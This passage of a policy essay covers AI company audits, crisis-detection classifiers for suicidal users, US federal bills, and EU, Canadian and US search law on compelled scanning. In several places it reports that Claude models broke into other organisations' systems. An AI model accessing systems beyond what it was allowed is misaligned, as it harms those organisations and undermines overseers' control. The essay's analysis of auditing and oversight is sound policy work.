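The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to move sooner. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That description fits the Claude break-ins, but not a failure to notice a suicidal user. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model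 safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

### A more demanding kind of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that cover a whole company, including the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The audits would examine misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. One kind of audit would therefore cover both chatbot crises and frontier risks.

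They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company, and the researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

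They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. For example, if an auditor approved a crisis classifier in March and the company retrained it in April, the approval would end in April. Under Adam's Law, the next scheduled audit could be almost two years away.

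To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditing firms, and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. This would be expensive, and few people have the necessary skills. Expanding auditing too quickly could produce the box-ticking they want to avoid.

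### What an auditor would need to see

To judge a detection system, an auditor would need at least:

- the written definition of each warning sign and the instructions given to reviewers
- every cut-off the company has used, with the date and reason for each change
- a random sample of conversations below the cut-off, with extra cases from just below it
- reviewers' decisions, including cases that they escalated and managers dropped
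- error rates by language and age group, and the time that cases spent waiting for review
- permission to send test conversations to the live service without notice

A sample of conversations below the cut-off is the easiest part of an audit to leave out and probably the most important. Suppose a company raises its cut-off a month before an audit, and reviewers then receive 4,000 fewer conversations a month. An auditor who read only flagged conversations would see precision rise and might think detection had improved. If the auditor instead read a random 200 of the conversations that the old cut-off would have caught, and 30 were real cases, the auditor could estimate that the company was missing about 600 more cases a month (roughly 400 to 800). Reading those 200 conversations at five minutes each would take about 17 hours.

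The new laws may not guarantee this access. Adam's Law entitles auditors to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might not include conversations that nobody has reviewed. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the broader phrase "all materials reasonably necessary". Both texts let the company restrict copying and require auditors to work on its premises. These are sensible precautions for private conversations, provided the auditor chooses the sample.

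Researchers would get less access under the Canadian bill. The Commission could accredit research organisations, show them an inventory of the data behind an operator's digital safety plan, and order the operator to share specific data. But a chatbot operator's inventory would exclude the content of conversations, so researchers could check whether the published totals add up but couldn't look for missed crises. In California, an earlier version of Adam's Law would have had the attorney general establish a process for qualified researchers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final text doesn't include one.

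Researchers don't always need to read users' conversations. They could give an operator a set of test conversations or a second classifier, and the operator could run either under an auditor's supervision and return only the counts. This would protect users' privacy better than sending transcripts to a university, though the researchers would have to trust the auditor.

### Federal proposals

Congress is considering proposals that would give the government a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

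Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so a developer would no longer be the final judge of a product it wants to sell. But the regulator would need enough experts to evaluate models quickly, and political pressure could influence its decisions.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch developers apply a threshold day by day instead of working out from documents a year later how it was applied. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the organisations whose systems the Claude models entered. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also set up government evaluations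 but would impose no binding federal safety standards.

Government reviewers need outside scrutiny too. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the White House to publish the framework it uses to review frontier models. If a government keeps its threshold secret, the public can't tell whether it approved a model because the model was safe or because the developer had influence.

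### When the law can make a company look

A legislature that requires companies to scan conversations may run into constitutional limits. The EU's Digital Services Act bans general monitoring duties for intermediaries. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied an older version of that ban and held that a court couldn't order a social network to filter everything its users stored for pirated music. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), it allowed an order to remove posts equivalent to one specific defamatory statement, as long as Facebook didn't have to assess the posts independently.

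A duty to find suicidal users looks more like the filter in *Netlog*, because the operator would have to examine everything every user writes and judge what it means. The ban might not protect chatbot operators, since it isn't settled whether they are intermediaries. Even if they aren't, EU privacy law would still limit what a member state could require.

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. The government's Charter Statement on Bill C-34, tabled in the House of Commons on October 19, explains that a law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. Under section 12 of the bill, operators don't have to search proactively for "harmful content". But that term, as defined, doesn't cover a user's own suicidal thoughts, so section 12 doesn't remove the implied need to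 scan for them under section 51. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot, which may be even more personal.

Canadian courts would have to decide whether a company's scan counts as a search by the state. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada held that security guards who opened a locker at a bus station weren't acting for the state, because they would have opened it without police involvement. An operator is in a similar position if it already scans for its own reasons, but not if it starts scanning only because of section 51. However, nothing goes to the police under section 51, which makes the intrusion easier to justify.

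US law raises a similar question. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, applied even to the optional tests, because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. It then upheld the warrantless tests because their purpose was safety rather than prosecution.

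This reasoning favours laws like New York's. Even if a court treated the required detection as a government search, it might find the search reasonable because the only result is a crisis notice. A law that required companies to scan for planned attacks and report them to the police would be harder to defend, because prosecutors could use the results as evidence.

A judge might then exclude the messages from a trial. But in *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed evidence that police had gathered in good faith under a statute later found unconstitutional. And if a referral had already prevented a shooting, excluding the messages wouldn't undo that. The larger risk for a legislature is that a court would stop the compelled scanning entirely.

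The law on child-abuse images requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A similar law on violent threats would avoid most of this problem, though companies could still choose not to look for threats.

### Where the sides disagree

Safety advocates want legal requirements for AI developers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups asked for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They also asked for mandatory, independent audits and opposed any federal law that would remove stronger state protections.

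Bereaved families want companies to act on what they know and to answer in court when they don't. Raine's parents asked the court to order OpenAI to end conversations about suicide methods, notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The Tumbler Ridge families argue that OpenAI should have gone to the police.

Civil-liberties groups are wary of these steps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has long opposed laws that push companies to scan private messages. But such groups don't necessarily oppose regulation, and EPIC, for example, asked Colorado for stronger chatbot rules. A privacy advocate can consistently support a ban on chatbots that encourage suicide while opposing a duty to report users who mention it.

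Industry groups mostly object to detailed requirements and their cost. According to a California Assembly analysis of Adam's Law, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the law's obligations overly prescriptive. TechNet, a technology trade group, was concerned about overlap with the state's earlier chatbot law, and the American Innovators Network argued that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. Companies support some regulation, though critics question how much. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill from Anthropic is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to block a dangerous model.

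The sharpest conflict over privacy is between some parents and some teenagers. A parent whose child died after months of conversations with a chatbot will reasonably ask why nobody called them. A gay teenager with hostile parents may have good reason to fear that call. Adam's Law helps by making an exception for notifications that could endanger the child, but the operator may not know enough about the parents to tell when it applies. In that case, connecting the teenager directly to a crisis line is safer.

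The sides also disagree about legal protection for honest mistakes. Existing protections often cover only one kind of error. American law shields banks from most lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, and online providers from most lawsuits over reports of child-abuse images. This protects them when they raise a false alarm. The due diligence defence in the Canadian bill mainly helps an operator that missed a warning. Companies would like protection for both kinds of error, but families fear that broad immunity would end lawsuits like the Raines'.

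A narrower protection could cover a missed warning or a mistaken referral if a trained reviewer had followed the company's published procedure and the company had recently measured both kinds of error. A company would lose it by never sampling cases below its cut-off, or by overruling its reviewers without recording why. Errors made before a reviewer sees the case would need a separate test, such as whether the classifier had met the regulator's accuracy target. Someone who lost an account or received a police visit by mistake should also have the right to make the company restore the account and correct its records, because a company that can't be sued has little other reason to do either.
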